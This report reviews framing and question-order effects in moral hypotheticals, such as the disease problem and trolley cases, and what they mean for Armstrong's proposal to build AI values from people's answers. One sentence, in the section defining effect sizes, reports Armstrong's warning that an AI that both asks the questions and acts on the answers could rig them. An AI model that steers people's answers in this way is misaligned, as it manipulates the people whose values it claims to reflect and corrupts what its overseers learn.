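# Framing and question-order effects in short moral hypotheticals, and what they mean for teaching values to AI

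## Short moral hypotheticals as a source of values

A short moral hypothetical is a question, usually a sentence or two long, that asks what would be right, or which outcome would be better, in an imagined situation. Philosophers use such questions to test moral theories, and psychologists use them to study how people reach moral judgments. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have proposed that an AI could put these questions to people, or predict what they would say, and assemble its own values from the answers. But the answers can change with the wording, the questions that came earlier and the form the answer has to take.

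In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong, then an AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asks whether a tribe of Neanderthals that turned up today should have human rights. Most people have never thought about this, but someone who hears the question will picture the tribe, compare a world where its members have rights with one where they do not, and prefer one of the two. If the answer is a firm yes, the AI would store the two situations, which one the person prefers, and an estimate of how strongly. It would also need to work out what the person's ideas of "rights" and "Neanderthal" correspond to in the real world. A weighted sum of this preference and many others gives a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world. The AI tries to make that number as high as it can.

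Like Armstrong, Irving and Askell (2019) propose learning human values by asking people questions. They start from the premise that these values are too complex for simple rules to describe. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) examines the assumption behind much of this work, that a reward or utility function models human preferences well enough for an AI to optimise it, and notes that critics have questioned this for years. Armstrong's proposal is unusually explicit about which answers should count.

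### Discovered and constructed values

Someone who says yes to the Neanderthal question might be reporting a value they already held, in which case the question measures that value and an odd answer is a measurement error. They might instead be forming a value as they answer, in which case the question helped create it.

Psychologists have evidence for the second possibility. In experiments reported in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A single stored ranking of the two bets could not produce both responses. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, and the 2006 book of the same name that he edited with Lichtenstein, generalise the point. People often work out a preference only when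 asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Some preferences are already settled, such as a liking for coffee in someone who has drunk it every morning for twenty years. Construction is most likely when the situation is unfamiliar or important values conflict, as in most moral thought experiments.

The distinction affects what an AI should do with answers that disagree. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines an AI trying to find out what a person would pay for a small violin. The AI considers the question at many times of day and in many phrasings, and the prices vary widely, with a mean of about 5.5. If the person has a true price and the rest is noise, the mean is a sensible estimate of it. But the imagined prices differ systematically between morning, midday and evening, and also when the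 description includes the (accurate) word "handmade". The AI could give the scarcer evening answers more weight, try to settle which time of day best represents the person, or ask whether the liking for handmade things is genuine or temporary. These are choices about how to construct a value, and more data would not settle them. Armstrong would have the AI consult the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them.

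Armstrong himself thinks human values are constructed. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he denied that there is any "true essence of human value" for an AI to reach. He did not take this as a reason for pessimism, because without such an essence, theory can neither guarantee that alignment will succeed nor show that it must fail.

### Armstrong's proposal, 2018–2019

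The proposal starts from the observation that very few of a person's preferences are active at any given moment. Someone absorbed in writing is not thinking about politics or personal safety, but a question would bring either to mind at once. Armstrong borrows a comparison from Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety: translators know a lot that they cannot access by introspection, and it comes to mind only when they have words or sentences to translate.

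*One-step hypothetical preferences* then gives a formal account of what a question brings to the surface. A person thinks with a mental model, which contains a number of variables. A state fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open. In Armstrong's example, a person gossiping about four friends keeps track of who is sleeping with whom and who believes what about it, and ignores everything else in the universe. The person's judgment is a function J, which takes two sets of states, S₁ and S₂, and returns a number. Its sign shows which set the person prefers, and its size shows how intensely (Armstrong admits that intensity is difficult to define). Swapping the two sets reverses the sign:

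J(S₁, S₂) = −J(S₂, S₁)

J has a value for only some pairs, perhaps just one. A gossip who values honesty might judge it worse, other things equal, for a friend to believe a lie about the affair. Armstrong later called this a partial preference, meaning a judgment within a mental model that one situation is better than another in a single respect. Another function maps each set of states to the possible worlds it describes.

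A hypothetical, in Armstrong's sense, is any short intervention that would cause the person to call up a model and judge something within it. It could be a friend's question, an email or an item on a television in the background. The person only has to think, not answer. Armstrong's proposal centers on a map from all such possible interventions to the models and judgments they would produce. Any one moment may be a bad time for thinking, so Armstrong extends the window to about a week. Nobody could observe the whole map in a real person, because it covers a vast number of events and only one of them can happen first, so the AI has to estimate it.

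Armstrong requires each intervention to be short and to be the first in its period, which should also be short. He wants something close to an unvarnished initial reaction, and he worries that an AI with more freedom to intervene could change the values it is only supposed to reflect. These restrictions leave very little direct evidence. In the violin case, he thinks a real AI could ask one question, perhaps two, before the person's attitude changed and made further answers unreliable. The AI would have to infer the rest from general knowledge, such as that this person tends to price things differently in the evening.

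Counting only first reactions gives some protection against order effects, which are changes in a person's answer caused by earlier questions. An AI that follows this rule cannot cause an order effect with its own earlier questions, though other events in the person's day still can. Short questions offer no similar protection against framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by describing the same situation in different words. Even the shortest question has to be worded somehow, and a very short one leaves out details that might have made the situation clearer.

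A one-step hypothetical is a question of this kind that may also raise an issue new to the person, while changing the person as little as possible. The Neanderthal tribe is one example, and Armstrong also suggests the trolley problem and unusual variants of it. He describes the step as the smallest possible move towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Armstrong asks only what this person would think on meeting a new problem, rather than what a wiser person would think.

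A reader asked whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people into choices they could as easily have made the other way. Armstrong answered "a bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, more than answers to familiar questions, which he calls zero-step hypotheticals. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of which phrasings lead to which answers is itself information about the person. That is a reasonable hope, but it requires the AI to know the pattern, and under the rule it can observe almost none of it in any one person.

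Another reader pointed out that preferences can change over time. A person may prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that J changes sign only when the options swap places. Armstrong replied that the preference is conditional on circumstances. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, from June 2019, he concedes a harder case, in which the person wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly predicts they will still want apples. He calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

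### Why not simulate long reflection?

An AI could instead model what a person would conclude after years of careful thought, and many philosophers would trust that conclusion over a first reaction. Armstrong explained his reluctance in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The usual target of long reflection is reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. Very simple or completely flat preferences reach that state easily, so pushing for agreement also encourages discarding preferences. Armstrong said the risk of losing valuable ones seemed to him much larger than any gain in elegance. A mind that thinks for centuries may also drift. A commenter on Armstrong's violin example argued the opposing case that people usually expect longer thought to make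 their opinions more valid, so perhaps the first answer is the tainted one. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a change of mind under reflection corrects the old value or replaces it. Correction is plausible for the price of a violin, but it is harder to say for the Neanderthals, at least for anyone who agrees with Armstrong that there is no true underlying answer.

### What Armstrong has changed since

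Armstrong worked on the one-step hypothetical in 2018 and 2019, but by his AXRP interview in September 2022 his focus had moved to concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly when the picture of the world behind it breaks down. His favourite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This approach still drew on human reactions. An AI might extrapolate low-level values first and then fit them to the person's meta-preferences, or work in the other direction, and Armstrong said that nobody yet knew which would work better. In an online comment, he described the shift as moving from aligning an AI to people's actual, idealised values to having an AI construct reasonable extensions of them.

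By 2026 the programme had become "value generalisation". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026) makes a practical and a theoretical case for it. The theoretical half argues that people do not currently know what they will prefer in future circumstances, and that it will always be possible to pressure or trick them into a particular answer. Judgements also still depend on wording. Plato is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong redescribes the chicken as a small pale fellow, held by the neck, whom Diogenes declares too stupid to be human. He thinks most people would side with the fellow based on that description alone. When he tried it on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model concluded that the fellow was clearly human.

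### Terms for measuring the effects

Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of a choice get the same answer. For example, an operation that 90 of 100 patients survive should be exactly as acceptable as one that kills 10 of 100. The redescribed chicken and the "handmade" violin are less clear examples, because the descriptions differ in information as well as wording. Procedure invariance requires that different ways of asking, such as choosing, rating and pricing, give the same ranking. The people who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other violated it.

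Much of the evidence on moral judgment comes from two trolley cases based on work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone takes an action that kills one. In Switch, the action is diverting the trolley onto a side track where one person stands. In Push, it is shoving someone into the trolley's path. People approve of diverting the trolley far more often than they approve of shoving someone, though the number of deaths is the same.

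Experimenters can test for an effect in two ways. In a between-subjects design, different groups see different versions, so half the participants might read about survivors and the other half about deaths. In a within-subjects design, each person sees all versions, perhaps a week apart. The between-subjects design shows how far the average answer moves but not which people would have changed their answer. A within-subjects design can show who changes, but people may remember their first answer and stick to it. Armstrong's rule puts an AI in much the same position as an experimenter using a between-subjects design, since each person gives only one first reaction.

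Researchers often report the size of a difference between groups as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Suppose one group rates the act in Push at 3.0 on a seven-point scale and another group, given different wording, rates it at 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of the second group lie above the first group's average, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are a poor guide to what an AI would do with the answers, because even a small shift can reverse the result of a weighted sum whose two sides are nearly equal.

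Whether values built from such answers are worth having depends partly on how large these shifts are and how reliably they appear. The shifts also affect how much control over those values goes to whoever chooses the wording, order and format of the questions. Armstrong warned early on that an AI that both asks the questions and acts on the results could have a reason to rig them.

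## Describing the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost

The best-known violation of description invariance comes from a question about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs, and the question told them to treat the estimates of each program's effects as exact. One group of 152 students read these descriptions:

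- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Another 155 students read the same story with these descriptions:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Programs A and C have the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. But 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with only 22% of the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and philosophers show it too, according to research collected in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*.

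All four programs save 200 people on average, so preferring the sure option or the gamble is not a mistake in itself. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) calls risk aversion "a taste, not an error". The problem is that the preference changes with the wording. Because the averages are equal, many of the students may also have been close to indifferent, in which case a slight push would be enough to change their choice.

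Near-indifference is a weaker explanation for the answers to another of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic questions, because its options were not equal. Most respondents preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100, and so chose the option that loses fewer lives on average (7.5 against 8). Another version split the same risk into two stages. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and lives were in danger only if it did. In that case, one program would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were the same as before, but respondents now preferred the second program, which loses more lives on average. They seem to have ignored the first stage and compared a certain loss with an uncertain one.

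### Prospect theory's explanation

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, a person first frames the options by picking a neutral reference point and seeing each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to it, and then evaluates them. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so each death is a loss.

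In the evaluation phase, an option that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q has the overall value

π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y)

Here v is the subjective value of an outcome and π is the weight the person gives to a probability. Each extra unit of gain or loss changes v less than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than that between winning $110 and $120. Losses also feel worse than equal gains feel good.

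To see how this reverses the choice, suppose that the value of saving x lives is x to the power 0.88, and that losing x lives is bad by the same amount. The exponent is one that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 from choices between money gambles. If people weight the chances at face value, the results are:

| Description | Sure option | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (value gained) | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure option |
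| Lives lost (value lost) | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 | Gamble |

Saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600, because 600 lives feel less than three times as valuable as 200. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so the gamble feels less bad than the certain loss. With an exponent of 1, the two options would tie in both rows. The extra pain of losses doesn't cause this reversal, because it multiplies both numbers in the bottom row by the same factor. In the 1981 version of the theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less than their full weight, which widens both gaps.

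The arithmetic correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but not how many people will choose each option. It also assumes that people adopt the reference point the wording suggests and understand the numbers exactly as stated. Critics have questioned both assumptions, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves called the theory approximate and incomplete.

### "Save" and "kill" in trolley cases

The trolley problem has no gamble in it, so it can test whether the effect depends on attitudes to risk. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one or another set of individuals would die. Half read a "kill" wording and half a "save" wording, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. In Switch, for example, people were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the question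 described this as saving the five rather than killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, stresses that all the participants knew that five people would live and one would die.

Prospect theory's account of the disease problem does not directly apply to Switch, because both options there have certain outcomes. A simpler explanation may be that "saving the five" draws attention to the people who benefit by mentioning them, while "killing the one" does the same for the victim. This differs somewhat from restating 200 survivors as 400 deaths, but it is probably closer to everyday moral questions, where the writer decides which details to leave out.

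Petrinovich and O'Neill were careful about how far to generalise. Their second study varied the order and context of the dilemmas. Across both studies, the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

### The size of the effect

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled the published experiments that compare positive and negative descriptions of a moral scenario. They began with 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They included only experiments in which both versions of the scenario had the same expected value. They counted decisions about someone else's medical treatment as moral, but not questions about the participant's own. For trolley cases, they treated acting to save the greater number as equivalent to the sure option.

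In between-subjects experiments, the average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly overall, this means roughly 61% say yes under one description and 39% under the other. Within-subjects experiments gave a d of 0.67, but the two numbers are not comparable because the within-subjects d is scaled by the spread of individual changes rather than the spread of answers.

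The results varied a lot from study to study. McDonald and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.32 between studies (a variance of about 0.10). If they are right, a new experiment with different materials could plausibly have a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to slightly above 1.

Some of this variation comes from the scenario. The average effect was 0.51 in experiments with lives at risk (214 effect sizes) and 0.43 in those without (25 effect sizes), but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that framing also matters for questions about topics such as fairness or dishonesty, though there are far fewer effect sizes for experiments without lives at risk. Results were similar for students and non-students, and for online and in-person studies.

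More of the meta-analysis's data come from the disease problem than the title suggests. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original problem and 91 from close variants, such as a different catastrophe or a different number of lives. The average was 0.55 for the original and 0.46 for everything else. Since the close variants averaged about 0.53, the other 36 effect sizes were presumably much smaller, averaging near 0.3 by a crude unweighted calculation. McDonald and colleagues do not report that figure, and a proper analysis might change it, but 0.3 is probably a better starting guess than 0.50 for an ordinary moral hypothetical.

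All these averages could be too high because of publication bias. A small study's estimate is noisy and reaches statistical significance only if it happens to be large. If researchers and journals leave the small studies without significant results unpublished, the average of the published ones will be larger than the true effect.

McDonald and colleagues checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect size against its precision. Without publication bias, large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely and evenly to both sides of it, forming an upside-down funnel. Their plot had few small studies with small effects, so one side of the funnel was partly empty.

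They then applied a correction called trim-and-fill. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side and recalculates the average, repeating this until the two sides balance. It then puts the removed studies back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each one on the empty side. The corrected estimate is the average of all the studies, real and imaginary. Here the method added 93 imaginary studies, and d fell from 0.50 to 0.22. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a d of 0.22 would be about 55% against 45%.

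The corrected figure has a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.28, but the real uncertainty is larger. Trim-and-fill assumes that the funnel is lopsided because studies are missing. If it is lopsided because the small studies really did have larger effects, for instance because more of them used the original disease problem, the method would correct too much. It could also correct too little, because it leaves any inflated results in place. McDonald and colleagues noticed an unlikely cluster of results right along the threshold for statistical significance. They suspect that journals favoured such results, or that some researchers, perhaps without realising it, adjusted their analyses until the results crossed the threshold. They conclude that the effect is between about a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

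### Large replications

Large studies that are reported whatever their results offer a better check than any statistical correction. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated the disease problem with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, put the Many Labs effect at d = 0.60. Their own survey, run from March to May 2020, gave each of 88,181 people in 47 countries one of the two versions, and the effect there was d = 0.69. The same conversion method gives a d of about 1.2 for the 1981 percentages.

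The original study therefore overstated the effect by a factor of about two. But both replications found an effect about three times the 0.22 that McDonald and colleagues estimated after correcting for bias. That correction seems too large, at least for the disease problem. It might still be about right for other moral scenarios, but this report includes no replication of comparable size for those.

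Rachev and colleagues had expected a somewhat larger effect than usual, because earlier work suggested that anxious people are more sensitive to framing. In their data, people under more stress did show a larger effect, but the relationship was very weak. The effect differed between countries and was smaller among the 6,946 people who said they recognised the problem. The participants were volunteers from social media, and almost three-quarters were women. This matters less for comparing frames than it would for an opinion poll, but it means the 0.69 is not an estimate for the world's population.

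Gaines's replication did not reproduce the framing effect. In September and October 2020, as part of a large American election survey, 1,000 people imagined being in charge of their state's pandemic policy. One group read that an option for loosening restrictions would save 200 of 600 people each week, and another read that it would result in 400 deaths. The gap between the two groups was only about 5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. It was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, though that group was too small for a firm conclusion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the overall gap was small because people answer more consistently when a decision is familiar and serious.

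Gaines also worded the positive version differently, writing "200 of those 600 people". This reminder of the total, which the original lacks, accidentally made it easier to see that the sure option and the gamble save the same number on average. Gaines compared the result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure. The failed replication is therefore an exception, and it is useful because a change of a few words may partly explain it.

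### Whether the two descriptions are equivalent

These figures measure how much answers change, but the changes violate description invariance only if both descriptions mean the same thing. If "saved" and "die" lead people to picture different outcomes, J, the judgment function in Armstrong's model, could be stable, and an AI could fix the problem by asking a clearer question. If people picture the same outcome and still change their answer, J itself depends on the description.

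David Mandel, a psychologist, argued in 2014 that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". Number words often mean "at least", as when a host says she needs four chairs but would accept five. On this reading, Program A saves between 200 and 600 people, while Program C, in which at least 400 die, saves no more than 200. It would then be sensible to choose A over the gamble and the gamble over C.

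Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". The gap between the two frames shrank, and 64% of participants said they had understood the original numbers as minimums. Only those participants showed the usual framing effect. But Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, point out that Mandel had only about 38 people in each group and that the reduction was not statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the same word in a yearly classroom demonstration, and the effect appeared every time.

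Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, also question Mandel's evidence about interpretation. Mandel's participants said how they had understood the numbers immediately after choosing a program, so they may have been justifying their choice. In an earlier experiment, Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question, and 79% of participants said they had read the numbers as precise. The framing effect appeared both in this group and among the rest. Claus and Walch then gave 52 German students both versions, with the German word for "exactly" added to every number except the 600, and again found a framing effect.

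| Study | Wording | Chose sure option, "saved" | Chose sure option, "die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Original | 72% | 22% |
| Mandel | Original | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel | "Exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes, reported by Simmons and Nelson | "Exactly" | 63% | 25% |
| Claus and Walch | "Exactly" (in German) | 52% | 35% |

The "at least" reading may account for some people's answers, but it does not explain the whole effect. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, notes that the reading does not obviously make even those people's choices rational. The original question had, after all, said that the estimates were exact.

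Another of Claus and Walch's experiments suggests that the tone of a phrase matters as well as the quantity. They told 101 students either that 200 people would be saved or that 400 would die, with "up to" or "at most" before the number. Both phrases set the same maximum, but "up to" produced the usual framing effect and "at most" reversed it. Claus and Walch's explanation is that "at most 200 will be saved" brings to mind the people who will not be.

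The original question also describes its options unevenly. It gives both the good and the bad outcome of the gamble, but for the sure option it mentions only the 200 survivors in one version and only the 400 deaths in the other. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied whether each option mentioned only the good part of its outcome, only the bad part, or both, which gives nine combinations in each frame. Each participant saw one combination and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

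DeKay and Dou's model scores a description +1 if it mentions only the good part of the outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad part, and 0 if it mentions both. The higher the gamble's score minus the sure option's score, the more people should prefer the gamble. In the classic problem this difference is 0 − 1 = −1 for lives saved and 0 − (−1) = +1 for lives lost, so the model predicts the usual switch from the sure option to the gamble. If the description of the sure option also includes what happens to everyone else, the difference is 0 in both frames and the effect should disappear. Across the 81 ways of pairing a positive with a negative version, the framing effect could grow, vanish or reverse, largely as the model predicted.

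Prospect theory does not easily explain this pattern. Under the theory, a chance that nobody will be saved has a value of zero, as *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* explains. Leaving that part of the gamble out of the description should therefore make no difference.

But when both options were described completely, the effect was still about half its usual size. That result initially came from only 97 people, so DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 participants whose profile matched the US Census. The remaining effect appeared again among the 477 who saw complete descriptions. This is the best evidence so far on the non-equivalence objection. A good part of the classic effect seems to come from information the descriptions leave out, which a more careful question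 could include. The rest remains even when people see all the numbers, and neither DeKay and Dou's original model nor its main competitors fully explain why.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that complete descriptions could still differ in what they suggest about the person who wrote them. Speakers usually have reasons for choosing one description over another, and listeners know this. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson had earlier found that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, a doctor who says that 80% of patients survive an operation probably thinks the odds are good, while one who says, equivalently, that 20% die may be giving a warning. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" might sound like a recommendation.

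Even with the numbers fixed and the descriptions complete, one version still talks about saving people and the other about deaths, so participants may infer something from the choice of wording. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would need to show this leakage case by case, and that it would not change the measured size of the effects anyway. In an experiment the inference is false, because chance determines which wording a participant sees, but the participants do not know that. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) argues that a person can break a rule of rationality in an artificial experiment by using a habit that works well in ordinary life. Listening for what a speaker implies is plausibly such a habit.

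If leakage explains the remaining effect, people's values may be steady, but their answers partly reflect what they took to be the question-writer's opinion. An AI that learned those answers as the respondents' own preferences would also learn some of that perceived opinion.

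## The order in which cases are asked

People's answers to a moral question can depend on which question they have just answered, even when the wording stays the same. The usual demonstration pairs Switch with Push. Most people who see Switch first approve of diverting the trolley. People who see Push first tend to object to the shove, and then judge Switch more harshly than they otherwise would. But approving of the diversion first does little to make people accept the shove.

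In a 2008 experiment by Alessandro Lanteri and two colleagues, 94% of participants found the diversion in Switch acceptable when they considered it first, compared with 78% when they considered it after Push. Order made little difference to Push, which 46% found acceptable when it came first and 48% when it came second. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same asymmetry in several earlier experiments, including some by researchers who had not been looking for it. They also reanalysed Petrinovich and O'Neill's data. On a scale from −5 to +5, participants rated Switch 2.9 on average when it came first, but 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which saving five patients meant killing a healthy person. Their ratings of the medical cases hardly changed with the order.

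Wiegmann and colleagues then ran an experiment with five trolley cases, ranging from Push to Switch. The three cases in between were one in which a trapdoor drops the victim onto the track and two in which the agent redirects a second train. One group judged the cases from most to least acceptable, and their ratings were much like those of people who judged each case alone. The other group started with Push, and their low ratings carried forward from case to case until they reached Switch. Wiegmann and Okan (2012) report in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* that individual participants who disagreed with acting in one case almost always disagreed in the next, but agreement did not carry over to cases that people normally reject.

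### Professional philosophers

If order effects come from inattention or from meeting a strange problem for the first time, they should be smaller in people who work on trolley cases professionally. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested this twice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), they compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, measuring how often participants gave Switch and Push the same rating on a seven-point scale. Equal ratings should be more common when Push comes first, because people then judge Switch more harshly, while seeing Switch first does less to soften their judgment of Push.

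The table combines results from that study, as given by Schwitzgebel (2011), with results from the larger study that followed.

| Participants | Rated both cases the same, Switch first | Rated both cases the same, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| 2012: philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| 2012: other academics | 55% | 71% |
| 2012: non-academics | 53% | 68% |
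| 2015: all participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| 2015: all participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

In the 2012 study, the gap was between 15 and 25 percentage points in every group, and philosophers showed no sign of being less affected by order than anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar order effects in cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. They also found them in cases comparing harmful actions with harmful omissions, such as snatching away a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer one.

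In their 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to show their expertise. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever that drops the victim in front of the trolley. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

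Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). A rating of 4 meant "neither good nor bad", so seeing another case first moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18), and Drop moved from 4.8 to 4.3 (d = 0.31). Push therefore became slightly more acceptable after Switch. An experiment needs nearly 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which may be why smaller studies of Push found no change in its ratings.

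The proportion who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24% to 45%. This suggests that the order determined whether at least a fifth of the participants treated the two cases as equivalent. The true proportion could be larger, because people who shifted in opposite directions would cancel out. But Schwitzgebel (2015) accepts that most respondents may have been unaffected. He still finds a 20% chance of being wrong about how steady one's judgments are worrying, especially when an argument depends on several of them in a row.

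Nothing the researchers measured about the philosophers clearly reduced the order effect. 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the main principle behind it, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about both, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups' order effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.06) and was one of many comparisons, so it is weak evidence that specialists are less stable.

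These results are compatible with a modest benefit from expertise. Across the 1,360 participants in this analysis, philosophers' equal ratings depended slightly less on order than other people's did (p = 0.08), and the confidence interval runs from almost no difference to a considerably smaller effect among philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study supports the claim that a philosophy PhD does not eliminate the order effect, but it was too small to show that a PhD makes no difference to the effect's size.

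They also tested whether reflection helps. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, and how they might respond to variants of the case or other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. This doubled the median time spent on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds. Reflection changed people's judgments, since only 39% of this group rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others, but the order effect was no smaller. A minute and a half is much shorter than the years of careful thought that some philosophers would trust, so this is weak evidence about long reflection. But it is evidence against the idea that a short pause is enough to make a quick moral answer stable.

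The same participants also answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about lives saved and the other about deaths. In the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. Again, neither the forced delay nor expertise reduced the effect, although 62% of the philosophers said they were familiar with research on framing.

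On the second problem, which used the opposite wording, answers moved closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against Mandel's "at least" reading. Each description was worded the same whether it came first or second, so on Mandel's account the framing effect should have been just as strong the second time. The argument isn't conclusive, because people might read the numbers as minimums and still be reluctant to switch from the gamble to the sure option within a minute or two.

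### Whether the order also changes principles

The most striking claim in the 2012 study concerned the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the traditional explanation of why Switch might be permissible when Push is not. In Push, the victim's body stops the trolley, while in Switch the five would survive even if nobody were on the side track.

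After the cases, participants said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The figure was 70% when the order of the moral luck cases also favoured treating similar cases differently, and 28% when the order of both pairs favoured treating them alike. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill in such cases consists largely of finding principles to justify a judgment already made.

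For an AI, this would be a more serious problem than unstable answers about trolleys. Armstrong would settle conflicts between preferences partly by consulting a person's meta-preferences, and a general principle like this one seems a natural source of them. If the order of two examples can change the principle, the AI can't use it as independent guidance about which example to trust.

But the effect did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. This small difference is in the opposite direction to the earlier one, and its confidence interval excludes a gap as large as the earlier study's 16 points. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the second questionnaire had no moral luck cases, put the disease-type problems before the question about principles and asked half the participants to reflect. Only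 66 philosophers new to this research answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether those changes matter. The researchers also did not repeat the manipulation that produced the gap between 70% and 28%. There is currently no good evidence that changing the order of two trolley cases changes the moral principles philosophers endorse.

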